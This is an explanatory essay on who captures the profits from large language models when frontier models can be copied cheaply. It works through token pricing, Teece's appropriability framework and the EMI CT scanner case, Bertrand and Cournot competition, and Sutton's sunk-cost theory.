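# Who Profits from Large Language Models When Leading Models Can Be Copied

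## The parties, and what it means to capture profit

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and then produces its own, such as answers, essays, computer code or the steps of a long task on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They are trained by a handful of companies known as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI division. The labs spend billions of dollars on training, and rivals soon offer something close for much less. Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of a technology's benefit that a party keeps as profit or savings. Investors, governments and the labs disagree about who will capture the value of large language models.

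### One payment, down the chain

Suppose a law firm pays for a program that checks contracts for risky clauses. The company that sells the program is an application builder, which means its product runs on a language model, either its own or another company's. If the model belongs to a lab, the program sends each contract a lawyer uploads to the lab through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets other software send text to the model and lets the lab bill for its use. The lab then runs its trained model to produce an answer, a step called inference.

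The lab needs machines for that, and it mostly rents them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies often buy their chips from Nvidia, which designs them and pays TSMC of Taiwan to make them. Chips and the gear around them account for about 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, a Fortune article on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

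Labs charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. In late 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. A 30,000-word contract is about 40,000 tokens, so reading it costs 16 cents, and a 1,500-word reply adds 4 cents. An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly as it reads, checks and revises, might make thirty such calls, which would cost $6. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* found that language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but warned that the cost of getting work done may rise anyway because agents use so many more tokens per task.

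A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anthropic keeps its file private, but other labs, including the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and adapt these open-weight models, though the training data and methods usually stay private. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and independent American companies run Moonshot's later Kimi K3 for paying customers. The money then goes to whoever runs the machines, and the lab that trained the model may receive none of it.

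Real companies also sit at several points of the chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and office software. It invests in Anthropic, is one of its largest suppliers and competes with it directly. Microsoft holds a similar position towards OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. The labs also sell applications, so an application builder may have to compete with its own supplier for customers.

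### What a $100 task leaves for each party

People who argue about AI profits often misunderstand one another because they mean different quantities. Value created is what a task is worth to the person who wants it done. Revenue is what a seller receives for doing it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving the customer. Profit, in the sense that matters for a lab's survival, is what remains after also subtracting the costs of research and training.

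An example with invented numbers shows the differences. Suppose a contract review is worth $100 to a law firm, meaning that the firm would pay up to $100 rather than go without it. The application builder charges $10, pays the lab $6 for tokens, and spends $3 on its own staff and sales. The lab pays a cloud company $3 to run the model. The lab also spent $4 billion on training, and for simplicity we assume that all of it went to renting computing from the same cloud company. If the lab sells one billion contract reviews before the model is out of date, training costs $4 per review. The cloud company thus takes in $7 per review, and the chip makers take in $4.

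| Party | Receives | Pays out | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $100 of value | $10 | $90 |
| Application builder | $10 | $6 for tokens, $3 for staff and sales | $1 |
| Lab | $6 | $3 to serve the task, $4 for training | −$1 |
| Cloud company | $7 | $4 for chips and gear, $2 for power, buildings and staff | $1 |
| Chip makers | $4 | $2 for design and manufacture | $2 |

The law firm's $90 is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its user and what the user pays. On this task, the lab's model helped create $100 of value, and the lab took in $6 of revenue, earned a gross margin of 50% and still lost $1.

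In practice, investors supply the missing dollar, and the lab passes it on to the cloud company and the chip makers, which book it as ordinary income. The investment firm Apollo (2026) thinks the industry as a whole currently works this way. In August 2026 its chief economist, Torsten Slok, put the profit margin of companies making chips and equipment at 41% and that of companies selling models and applications at −59%. He concluded that the chip makers' profits will last only as long as investors keep covering the losses. The calculation, which Fortune (2026) describes, groups labs with application builders, so it cannot show which of them loses the money.

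Published accounts rarely separate these quantities as clearly as the table does. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating profit of $1.62 billion when paper changes in the value of its convertible notes and some other items are left out. Outsiders can't work out its gross margin because, as Sacra points out, the computing costs it publishes cover more than serving customers.

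### A large bill before the first sale

Ordinary software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Once a company has paid its programmers to build a word processor, almost all the revenue from each additional customer is profit. A language model also costs a lot to develop, but every token it produces afterwards uses chip time and electricity. Economists call the cost of supplying one more unit the marginal cost, and for a lab it is small but never zero.

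Call the training cost F, the number of tasks sold N, the price per task p and the cost of serving one task c. Then

profit = N × (p − c) − F

and the lab breaks even when N = F / (p − c). With the numbers above, that is $4 billion divided by $3, or about 1.33 billion tasks. At two billion tasks the lab would make $2 billion. Now let a competitor force the price down from $6 to $4. The lab earns $1 on each task instead of $3, and it must sell four billion tasks to break even. A price cut of one third has tripled the sales it needs.

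Copying hurts the original lab because of F. A competitor that reached a similar model for $200 million, perhaps by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), could charge $3.20 and break even on the same billion tasks. At that price the original lab would lose $3.8 billion. It would still lose less by matching the price than by losing its customers, since each sale brings in a little more than it costs to serve, but it would never recover its training costs.

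A lab must also pay F again for each new model, and F keeps growing. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. A lab can make good money on each model taken by itself and still run a loss every year because it is already paying for the next, larger one.

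### Why inventors lose: Teece and the CT scanner

Inventors had this trouble long before AI. In 1986 the economist David Teece published an article about how an innovator can lose out to "a fast second or even a slow third", as quoted in *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*. His revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the full argument, which rests mostly on two ideas.

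One factor is appropriability, or how far an innovator can stop others from copying what it has made. It depends on the law and on the nature of the innovation. Coca-Cola can sell its drink everywhere without giving away the formula for the syrup, so its appropriability is tight. Teece's opposite example is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources. Anyone who learns it can use it. Patents give limited protection because rivals can often invent around them at modest cost, and a trade secret is safe only if the product on sale does not reveal it. Teece thought tight appropriability was the exception.

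The other idea is the complementary asset, something other than the invention that a company needs to sell it, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair service. Some of these assets are generic. For example, many factories can make running shoes, so the designer of a new shoe can hire one on ordinary terms. Others are specialised to the product, slow to build and owned by few companies. If copying is hard, an innovator who lacks them has time to build them or can license the invention. If copying is easy, the innovator and the imitators all need the same scarce asset, and its owner can set the terms. Teece argued that in the extreme case the owner could take all of the profit.

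Who profits also depends on timing. While very different designs are still competing, sales are small and nobody gains much from a big factory. Once one design has won, companies compete on price and volume, and those with the specialised assets have the advantage.

Teece's leading case is EMI, a British company that made electronics but was best known for records. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the CT scanner, which uses a computer to turn X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. EMI placed the first one in a London hospital in 1972 and entered the United States the next year. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a business history of the episode, reports that American scanner sales grew from $7 million in 1973 to $360 million in 1977. EMI's share of that market over those five years was 100%, 98%, 71%, 37% and 41%.

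Competitors kept improving the machine. EMI's first commercial scanner took five minutes to scan a head; by 1975 other companies had machines that took about five seconds. EMI had filed for patents, but most competitors ignored them, hoping that courts would throw them out or that EMI would settle. Scanners were complicated, so hospitals needed training and quick repairs, but at the end of 1974 EMI had only five people doing sales and service in the United States. General Electric had the country's largest direct sales network for radiology equipment, and radiologists had long bought from the established X-ray companies. General Electric's market share rose from 3% in 1976 to 17% in 1977, and by Teece's account it led the market soon afterwards. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year that EMI's losses on scanners led to its takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries. General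 Electric later bought the scanner business.

Teece reads this as loose appropriability combined with missing complementary assets, and the history mostly supports him. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* also blames distraction, since EMI was buying the Blackpool Tower and a chain of restaurants while its medical side went for some time without a full-time head. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, writing with the labs in mind, say that EMI reinvested all its scanner revenue in staying ahead. Mitchell found that the medical expansion strained the company's finances, but so did setbacks in the music business. Copying alone cannot explain the collapse, since EMI regained the American lead in 1977 after releasing a better scanner and expanding its American sales and service operation. American competitors also paid EMI "handsomely" for the use of its patents, according to The Independent's obituary, *Sir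 Godfrey Hounsfield*.

### The rival answers

For a language model, Teece's framework directs attention to how easily rivals can reproduce a lab's model and to who owns the other things it takes to sell one. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply it directly. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep new companies out for long, and they list six complementary assets that might, including computing power, the capacity to serve a model to many users, and training data that is not public. Others look at the same industry and expect the profit to end up elsewhere. There are four main answers:

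- Competition will strip the labs of profit and leave most of the value with users, because customers can change supplier by editing a setting and cheap open-weight models limit what anyone can charge (Garicano and Saa-Requejo hold this view).
- A few model makers will stay profitable, either because incumbents control the complementary assets, as Azoulay and colleagues argue, or because agents have made tokens worth far more to buyers while the cost of producing them has dropped, as the industry analysts Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue.
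- Chip makers and cloud companies will take the profit, because every lab has to buy from them and there are few of them.
- Application builders, and the firms that reorganise their work around AI, will take it, because knowing how to put a model to use is scarcer than the model.

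## The case that competition will strip model makers of profit

The view that competition will leave the labs with little profit first reached a wide audience on 4 May 2023, when the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document that someone had posted anonymously on a public Discord server. The document was headed "We Have No Moat". Investors use "moat" to mean whatever protects a profitable business from competitors. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that the document had appeared inside Google in early April.

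### The Google memo

Sernau was writing about the previous few weeks. Meta had released the code of its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 but withheld the weights, which leaked within about a week. Programmers began adapting the model with low-rank adaptation, which trains a compact correction to a model's parameters instead of retraining them all. This cost about $100 for the most popular sizes. On 30 March, a team from several universities released Vicuna, which it had trained for $300, partly on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In April, Berkeley released Koala, which it had trained for $100. In a test, human judges preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time.

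Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking their knowledge with them, and anyone could now afford to experiment. Customers, Sernau argued, would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Sernau advised Google to publish the weights of some of its smaller models to get the kind of free labour that Meta, which Sernau called "the one clear winner", was getting from everyone who built on LLaMA.

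Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published the memo with a note that they disagreed with it. Some of its evidence was thin. Vicuna's supposed parity with Google's chatbot rested on scores from another language model, a method Sernau called suspect, and most of the cheap models were built on a base model that Meta had paid to train. Sernau also thought that giant models were slowing Google down, but the leading labs kept building them and customers kept paying. In the newsletter *Patience on AI*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. By the same account, Meta released a closed frontier model and, three days later, an open-weight one, and gets no direct income from either. The part of the memo that has lasted is its claim that a free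 model that is nearly as good limits what anyone else can charge.

### Why two identical sellers earn nothing

In 2026, those who hold this view rely less on hobbyists than on the theory of price competition. In July, *Up the Stack*, by computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Princeton visiting fellow Akash Kapur, applied that theory to raw inference, meaning tokens sold through an API without a product built on top. The paper starts from a result named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

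Suppose the lab in the contract example, which charges $6 for a review that costs it $3 to serve, has one rival with an identical model and identical costs. If both charge $6 and split a market of a billion reviews, each earns $1.5 billion above the cost of serving. If the first lab cuts its price to $5.90, every customer switches to it because the models are identical, and it earns $2.9 billion while its rival earns nothing. The rival's best response is to charge $5.80. The same reasoning applies at every price above $3. At $3, a lab that cut its price further would lose money on each review, and one that raised its price would lose every customer, so both stay there.

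Each lab now sells at cost and recovers none of the $4 billion it spent on training. That spending doesn't keep the price up, because each lab has already spent the money and can't get any of it back by refusing a sale. Economists call the result a paradox because two sellers are enough to push the price as low as a hundred would.

Unequal costs change the outcome a little. If one lab can serve a review for $2 and the other needs $3, the cheaper lab charges just under $3, takes the whole market and keeps about $1 per review. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proves much the same result for a platform on which model providers bid for each user's queries. Nearly all the queries go to the cheapest provider that meets the required quality, and its profit per query settles at the difference between its own average cost and the next lowest. Exceeding the required quality earns a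 provider nothing extra. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes a similar market as one extreme the industry might reach, with dozens of routers, programs that choose a model for each task, auctioning work among "hundreds of low-margin model-farms".

Most real sellers escape the paradox, so Narayanan and Kapur have to show that sellers of inference can't. They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, and that hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see how close they are. Apple avoids such comparisons by declining to compete on measurable things such as gigahertz and megapixels. The labs' costs are also similar, because new training methods spread quickly between them, and running costs vary even less than training costs. Geography doesn't protect labs either, since they can serve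 customers almost anywhere, whereas many railways had local monopolies.

In the textbook game, each seller sets its price once. In practice, sellers compete every day, and each may keep its price high for fear of starting a price war, as railways and utilities sometimes did. Narayanan and Kapur think that fierce competition from models just below the frontier rules this out. Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree, arguing that if the leading labs quietly raised prices together, many customers would switch to less capable models.

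On this view, customers could easily switch models because nothing ties them to one. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and similar effects protect Uber and Booking.com. Using a model through an API creates no such effect, and a company keeps the data it uses to adapt a model to its own work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo do see one way a lab might build a lasting advantage. Google's search engine improved with every search, which helped it beat Microsoft, and coding models might improve with use in the same way. But business contracts usually bar labs from training on customers' data.

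The argument depends most on the assumption that models are alike, which is only roughly true. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, counted about half a dozen organisations with "pretty-much equivalent" frontier models in February 2026, and knew of no mechanism that would let one of them pull away for good. In July Evans added that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies had gone from nowhere to back on the leaderboards within six months. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, also expect competition to stay fierce, but they think the products differ. One model may be better at code and another at mathematics, and some users like Claude's manner more than ChatGPT's, so customers may go on paying for both. They offer this as a reason why no lab will end up with a monopoly, but it is also a reason why prices may never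 fall all the way to cost.

Prices are now above cost. Evans cites reports that inference earns gross margins of 40–50%, and attributes current market conditions to a shortage of computing power. Bertrand's argument assumes that sellers can serve every customer a price cut brings, which a lab short of chips can't do. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass. Their forecast is for a mature industry, where bigger training runs no longer produce much better models, so one year's accounts can't confirm or refute it.

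### Why anyone would enter

Under Bertrand's result, a second lab would expect to earn nothing on a $4 billion model, so it would have no reason to train one, and the first lab could charge what it likes. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second factory opened, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory. Some legal scholars, notably Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, fear that AI will become a monopoly for this reason.

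Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs little relative to the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, cost perhaps $1 billion to train, compared with about $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in expected revenue. A market that large can support several labs. They also argue that coming second is cheap, because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they write, a rival could have built alongside the first railway within a few years and competed on price. Their argument depends on copying being that cheap, which is a separate question.

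To show where this could lead, Goldstein and Salib describe one plausible future among many, in which the world economy grows by 10% a year, from $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. By then, four labs have automated about 6% of it and take in $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery chain's, so each makes $100 billion. That is a very large profit by today's standards, but a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is now.

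### How a weaker rival caps the leader's price

A rival can limit the leader's price without being as good as the leader. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a buyer if a model gets it right and nothing if it doesn't. The leading model succeeds 90% of the time. A rival succeeds 70% of the time and sells at its cost of $1. The rival gives the buyer an expected $70 of value for $1, a gain of $69. The leader gives the buyer an expected $90 of value, so it can charge up to $21 and still match that gain.

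Now let both models improve, to 99% and 98%. The rival offers a gain of $97, and the leader can charge no more than $2. The leader fails one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, and its highest possible price has dropped by more than 90%. If it costs the leader $3 to serve the task, it can't make the sale at a profit at all. In general

highest price = rival's price + value of the task × (leader's success rate − rival's success rate)

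The leader's quality matters only to the extent that it exceeds the next-best model's. *Markets for Models* (2025) extends this result to a buyer who can use several models together. When the buyer takes them all, each seller charges what the buyer would lose by leaving its model out. If there is only one seller, it charges the model's full value to the buyer.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that a lab can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest model can do and no open-weight model can. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight releases limit what labs can charge for a given quality "even in the absence of user migration", because buyers can threaten to leave. Its leading example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. Patience makes the same point about open-weight models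 in general.

Buyers who can check the work can push the price down further. If checking is free and each attempt is independent of the last, a buyer can keep asking the 70% model until it succeeds, at an average cost of $1 ÷ 0.7, or $1.43. To compete, the 90% model must then cost less than $1.29 per attempt, far below $21. Few tasks meet both conditions, because checking takes time and a model that fails once on a hard problem often fails on it again, but writing software that can be checked with tests comes fairly close.

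This argument is weaker for valuable tasks. By the same formula, a gap of one percentage point lets the leader charge $101 on a task worth $10,000. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. They use the comparison to show how tightly cheap alternatives limit what the leader can charge, but customers were buying Opus at almost 22 times the price. A job that produces 200,000 output tokens would cost 23 cents with MiniMax and $5 with Opus. If the job is worth $100, Opus has to succeed only about five percentage points more often to be the better buy. Prices have also fallen unevenly. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the cheapest class of models halved in price about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no such trend.

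### Railways, fibre and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur looked for precedents in six industries that also needed huge investment before they could sell anything: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip fabrication. They concluded that in the first four, competition, regulation or commoditization left the companies that built the capacity with thin margins and ruined many of them.

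Until 1860, while demand exceeded the network's capacity, investment in American railways returned an estimated 15% a year, counting both direct and indirect gains. Then capacity caught up with demand, and many railways went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost about $2 trillion in market value. Airlines have typically kept 2–4% of revenue as net profit, often less than their cost of capital, and their investors as a group have lost money over eight decades. The gains went largely to the industries that used the networks.

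Cloud computing and chip fabrication have kept good margins despite needing a lot of capital. Cloud companies sell managed services that are hard to leave, charge customers for moving data out and sign them to spending commitments. TSMC came close to a monopoly on making the most advanced chips. The paper concludes that a business needing this much capital can keep good margins only if it becomes something like enterprise software, which has held gross margins of 75% or more for decades, or if the market narrows to very few sellers. It expects the frontier to stay competitive and the labs to try the software route by moving into applications. This forecast leaves out the possibility that one lab's models might start improving themselves so quickly that no rival could catch up.

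Evans prefers to compare model makers with mobile networks rather than fibre. Fibre mostly requires digging trenches once, but a mobile network has to buy more equipment as traffic grows, just as a lab needs more chips. Mobile traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude over 20 years. The industry takes in $1 trillion a year and invests $200 billion, but its share prices have stayed flat because companies further up the chain captured the value. Even TSMC's net income of $53 billion was less than half of Apple's.

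Evans warns that none of this predicts anything. The history of chip fabrication could equally support the opposite conclusion, since the cost of an advanced factory doubled about every four years until the number of leading manufacturers had fallen from dozens to one. If training follows that path, the surviving labs might set their own prices. Evans claims only that the labs are now heading towards commodity infrastructure, and that something would have to change for there to be any other outcome.

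### Whether regulation kept the profits down

Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, reads the same history differently. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage, so competition can't fully explain why railways failed to keep the gains they created. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives three other causes. The law came to require railways to charge reasonable rates based on weight and distance, so they couldn't take a share of what a farmer earned. They couldn't see which farms were most profitable. They also lacked the skills and capital to run farms, and regulators blocked their attempts to extend their power into other businesses. Electricity companies faced similar limits, and telecoms carriers somewhat looser ones.

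Kshirsagar doubts that any of these limits applies to AI. No regulator caps the price of a token. The company that runs a model can see from the traffic which customers' products are succeeding, and Microsoft and Google already sell software that competes with those products. If Kshirsagar is right, the old industries made poor profits for reasons that don't apply to AI, and their record is weak evidence of what AI companies will earn.

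Narayanan and Kapur treat this as a dispute about how to read history, and answer it with theory. Bertrand's argument holds without a regulator, and they think inference meets its conditions better than railways or airlines ever did. The dates also partly support their view. A financial panic hit the railways in 1873, and Congress first regulated their rates in 1887, with little effect for nearly two decades by Kshirsagar's own account. Railway investors had therefore lost heavily before federal limits on rates took hold, although a few states had already set maximum charges. But theory can't settle what happens in a market that has already narrowed to a few owners, which is Kshirsagar's worry. Prices there depend on whether outside competitors remain, and Kshirsagar also names open-weight models as the main force that could keep the gains spread widely.

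### Recouping $4–8 trillion

Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much the AI industry would have to sell to make up for thin margins and recover its investment. Estimates of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s run from $4 trillion to $8 trillion. To earn that back over five years, the industry would need $0.8–1.6 trillion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5%, which is higher than airlines earn, that would require revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The higher figure is more than a quarter of the world's current output.

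This calculation is probably too harsh. Net margin is what remains after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. An airline's 3% net margin already accounts for that year's wear on its aircraft, and a 5% net margin for AI companies would likewise account for that year's depreciation of chips and buildings. If depreciation costs the industry $0.8–1.6 trillion a year, and staff, power and everything else take half of revenue, a 5% net margin requires revenue of about $1.8–3.6 trillion a year.

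That figure is still more than 25 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, and it could be too low. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), who also expect models to become commodities, argue that AI chips last one to three years while their owners write them off over five or six. They put the industry's revenue shortfall at more than $1.5 trillion a year by 2030.

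Competition would hurt some parts of this investment more than others. Even a price at marginal cost would pay for the chips that answer requests, because their rent is part of the marginal cost of a token, unless owners have built too much and will rent for whatever covers the electricity, as happened with fibre. That price would not pay for any of the training.

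## The case that a few model makers will stay profitable

People who expect the labs to stay profitable argue that competition need not push the price of a token all the way down to its marginal cost. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that entering the industry is so expensive that it will have only three or four firms, and that when so few firms each pursue their own interest, their margins settle at a level that is neither zero nor "astronomical". Anthropic gains if investors believe this, but the argument uses economics much older than the company, and readers can check the reasoning themselves.

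### What three sellers can charge

Amodei was referring to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described a market in which sellers decide how much to produce and the price then adjusts until buyers take all of it. In Bertrand's version, sellers set prices and can serve every customer. Labs look more like Cournot's sellers in one respect, because they have to book computing power long before they know how much of it they will sell. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei defended Anthropic's relatively cautious spending plans by saying that a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. After booking its chips, a lab that cuts prices can gain only as many customers as those chips can serve.

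Suppose that the price of a task depends on how many tasks all the firms sell together:

price = a − Q

Here Q is the number of tasks in millions, c is the cost of serving each task, and a − c is $100. The buyer willing to pay the most would therefore pay $100 more than the task costs to serve, and the price would fall to cost if the firms sold 100 million tasks.

With three firms, each sells 25 million tasks at $25 above cost and earns $625 million before paying for its entry. No firm can earn more by changing its sales while the other two keep theirs the same. A firm that raised its sales to 30 million would push the margin down to $20 and earn $600 million. One that cut its sales to 20 million would raise the margin to $30 and also earn $600 million. In general, each of n firms earns (100 / (n + 1))² million dollars before paying for its entry.

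| Firms | Price above cost | Each firm earns before its entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $2,500 million |
| 2 | $33 | $1,111 million |
| 3 | $25 | $625 million |
| 4 | $20 | $400 million |
| 9 | $10 | $100 million |

Now suppose that it costs $500 million to train a competitive model. Three firms would each earn $625 million and keep $125 million after paying for training. A fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to $400 million and lose $100 million itself, so it stays out. The three stay profitable without colluding or competing less hard because nobody can enter at a smaller scale, which also limits their profit. Any training cost between $400 million and $625 million leaves room for exactly three firms, so each could keep anywhere from nothing to $225 million.

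This result depends on newcomers paying as much to enter as the incumbents did. If a copier can enter for $100 million, the market can support nine firms. Each earns $100 million before entry costs, so the copiers break even and a leader that spent $500 million loses $400 million.

### Copies that arrive late

Cournot's theory assumes that all firms sell identical products at the same time. Copies of leading models are usually somewhat worse than the original and arrive months later, and both differences help the leader.

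To include the delay in the example, suppose that the earnings in the table are for one year and that a new generation then makes every model worthless. Three labs spend $500 million each, and copiers can enter after four months for $100 million. Four copiers enter, because each of the seven firms then earns $104 million over the remaining eight months. Each leader earns $208 million before the copiers arrive and $104 million afterwards, so it loses about $188 million. If copying takes eight months, only one copier can enter profitably, and each leader earns $550 million, which is $50 million more than it spent.

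Labs that expected the four-month case would not all spend the $500 million. Two leaders would still lose about $26 million each, while a single leader would make more than $400 million because it would have the whole market until the copiers arrived. Fast copying can therefore reduce the number of labs at the frontier as well as their profits. The actual speed and cost of copying have to be measured, but the arithmetic shows why a few months matter so much to the argument.

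### Why a bigger market need not fill with rivals

The argument so far has treated the cost of entry as outside firms' control. The economist John Sutton developed a theory of industries in which firms choose how much to spend. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) compares that theory with the history of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back by leaving the market, such as what it spent on an advertising campaign or a training run.

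Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate the theory in a few lines. If technology alone sets the entry cost, and buyers spend a fixed total, then

number of firms = √(total spending ÷ entry cost)

A $100 billion market with a $4 billion entry cost has room for five labs. If the market grows to $400 billion and the entry cost stays the same, it has room for ten.

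Sutton's firms can also spend on research or advertising that makes buyers willing to pay more. The same improvement earns more in a larger market because it reaches more customers, so beyond a certain market size the firms start to outspend one another, and any that don't keep up lose customers. From then on, competing costs more as the market grows. If each lab in the $400 billion market has to spend $16 billion, the market can still support only five. In Ford and Stern's simulation, the number of firms peaks at about three and then slowly falls.

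Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply this logic to language models. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training had been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, the market has to triple every year to support the same number of labs, and they considered it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. They thought rising costs had already helped push out some contenders. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

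Korinek and Vipra's own evidence from that year also shows that the market was far from settled. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They judged the market to be close to Bertrand competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

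Sutton's argument depends on two conditions in an industry. The first is that buyers agree on which products are better. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, contrast this with markets in which people have different favourites, as they do among shops in different parts of a town. In the standard theory of such markets, the number of firms keeps growing as the economy does.

The other is that quality comes mainly from a fixed cost rather than a cost per unit sold. Berry and Waldfogel (2003) tested this on American cities in *Product Quality and Market Size*. A newspaper improves by hiring more reporters, which costs the same however many copies it sells. Larger cities had better newspapers, and the market did not split among many small papers. A restaurant improves by spending more on each meal, and larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share.

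Language models have both kinds of cost. Training is one large expense that improves every answer, as a newspaper's spending on reporters improves every copy. But a lab can also get better answers by letting a model work longer on each request. That cost is paid per request, like a restaurant's cost per meal, and a smaller company can pay it too. The more the gains come from longer work on each request, the weaker Sutton's reason is for expecting only a few labs.

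The OECD brief describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic because of high entry costs. But it also reports that the number of developers with the best model available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically kept that position for only a few months. Those eight include makers of cheap models, so the count doesn't show that eight labs can afford to compete for the strongest model.

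Sutton's theory may explain why three labs would be left, but it doesn't explain why those three would earn more than they spend. In the version that Ford and Stern use, firms keep entering until the last one only breaks even, and buyers receive the gains from a growing market as better products. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, reviews the wider research and similarly warns that concentration alone is a poor measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply have won more customers.

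### The comparison with cloud computing

Amodei's example of a profitable industry with few firms is cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" players. The three largest held 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD brief. Amodei argued that a new entrant with $100 billion to invest would still be betting that it could learn everything the incumbents know how to do. Dwarkesh Patel added that if the entrant succeeded, it would lower profits for everybody, which is the situation the fourth firm faces in the example.

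It is hard to tell from the cloud companies how much high entry costs matter by themselves. High entry costs have done little for airlines' profits. The cloud companies also have captive customers, as Narayanan and Kapur point out, so their record can't show how high entry costs would affect a lab whose customers can leave easily.

Cloud companies are also safe from the kind of rival that causes the most trouble in the example, because a data centre can't be downloaded. A company that wants to match Amazon's data centres has to build its own and pay roughly what Amazon would pay, whereas a lab may be able to catch up cheaply by distillation.

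Amodei answers that models differ in skills and style more than cloud services do, which would soften price competition. But this is in tension with Sutton's argument, which is strongest when buyers agree on which product is best. If buyers have different favourites, there is also room for more labs, each with its own specialty. Both arguments can be partly true, since customers might agree that all three leading models beat the rest and still disagree about which of the three to use.

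### The race argument

A newer argument is that labs can stay ahead by selling a better model by the time a copy of the old one arrives. Nicolas (2026), in the December essay *The moat is moot*, accepts that a model loses its advantage within three or four months and that the price of any fixed level of ability collapses. But Nicolas argues that the labs keep their lead because Anthropic and OpenAI release new models at a median interval of eight weeks, while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

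Nicolas's evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy tokens from many suppliers. In January 2026 closed models cost on average 4.3 times as much as open ones, at $1.21 per million tokens against $0.28. By October they cost 6.2 times as much, at $0.52 against $0.084. Nicolas reasons that this premium should have shrunk if copying were eroding closed models' lead.

In dollars, the price gap between closed and open models did shrink, from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents. A lab pays for its training in dollars, so it had to sell more than twice as many tokens in October to collect the same premium. These figures are also averages, which change when customers move between cheap and expensive models as well as when prices change. But they show that many buyers who could easily have switched were still paying extra after nine months of heavy competition from open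 models.

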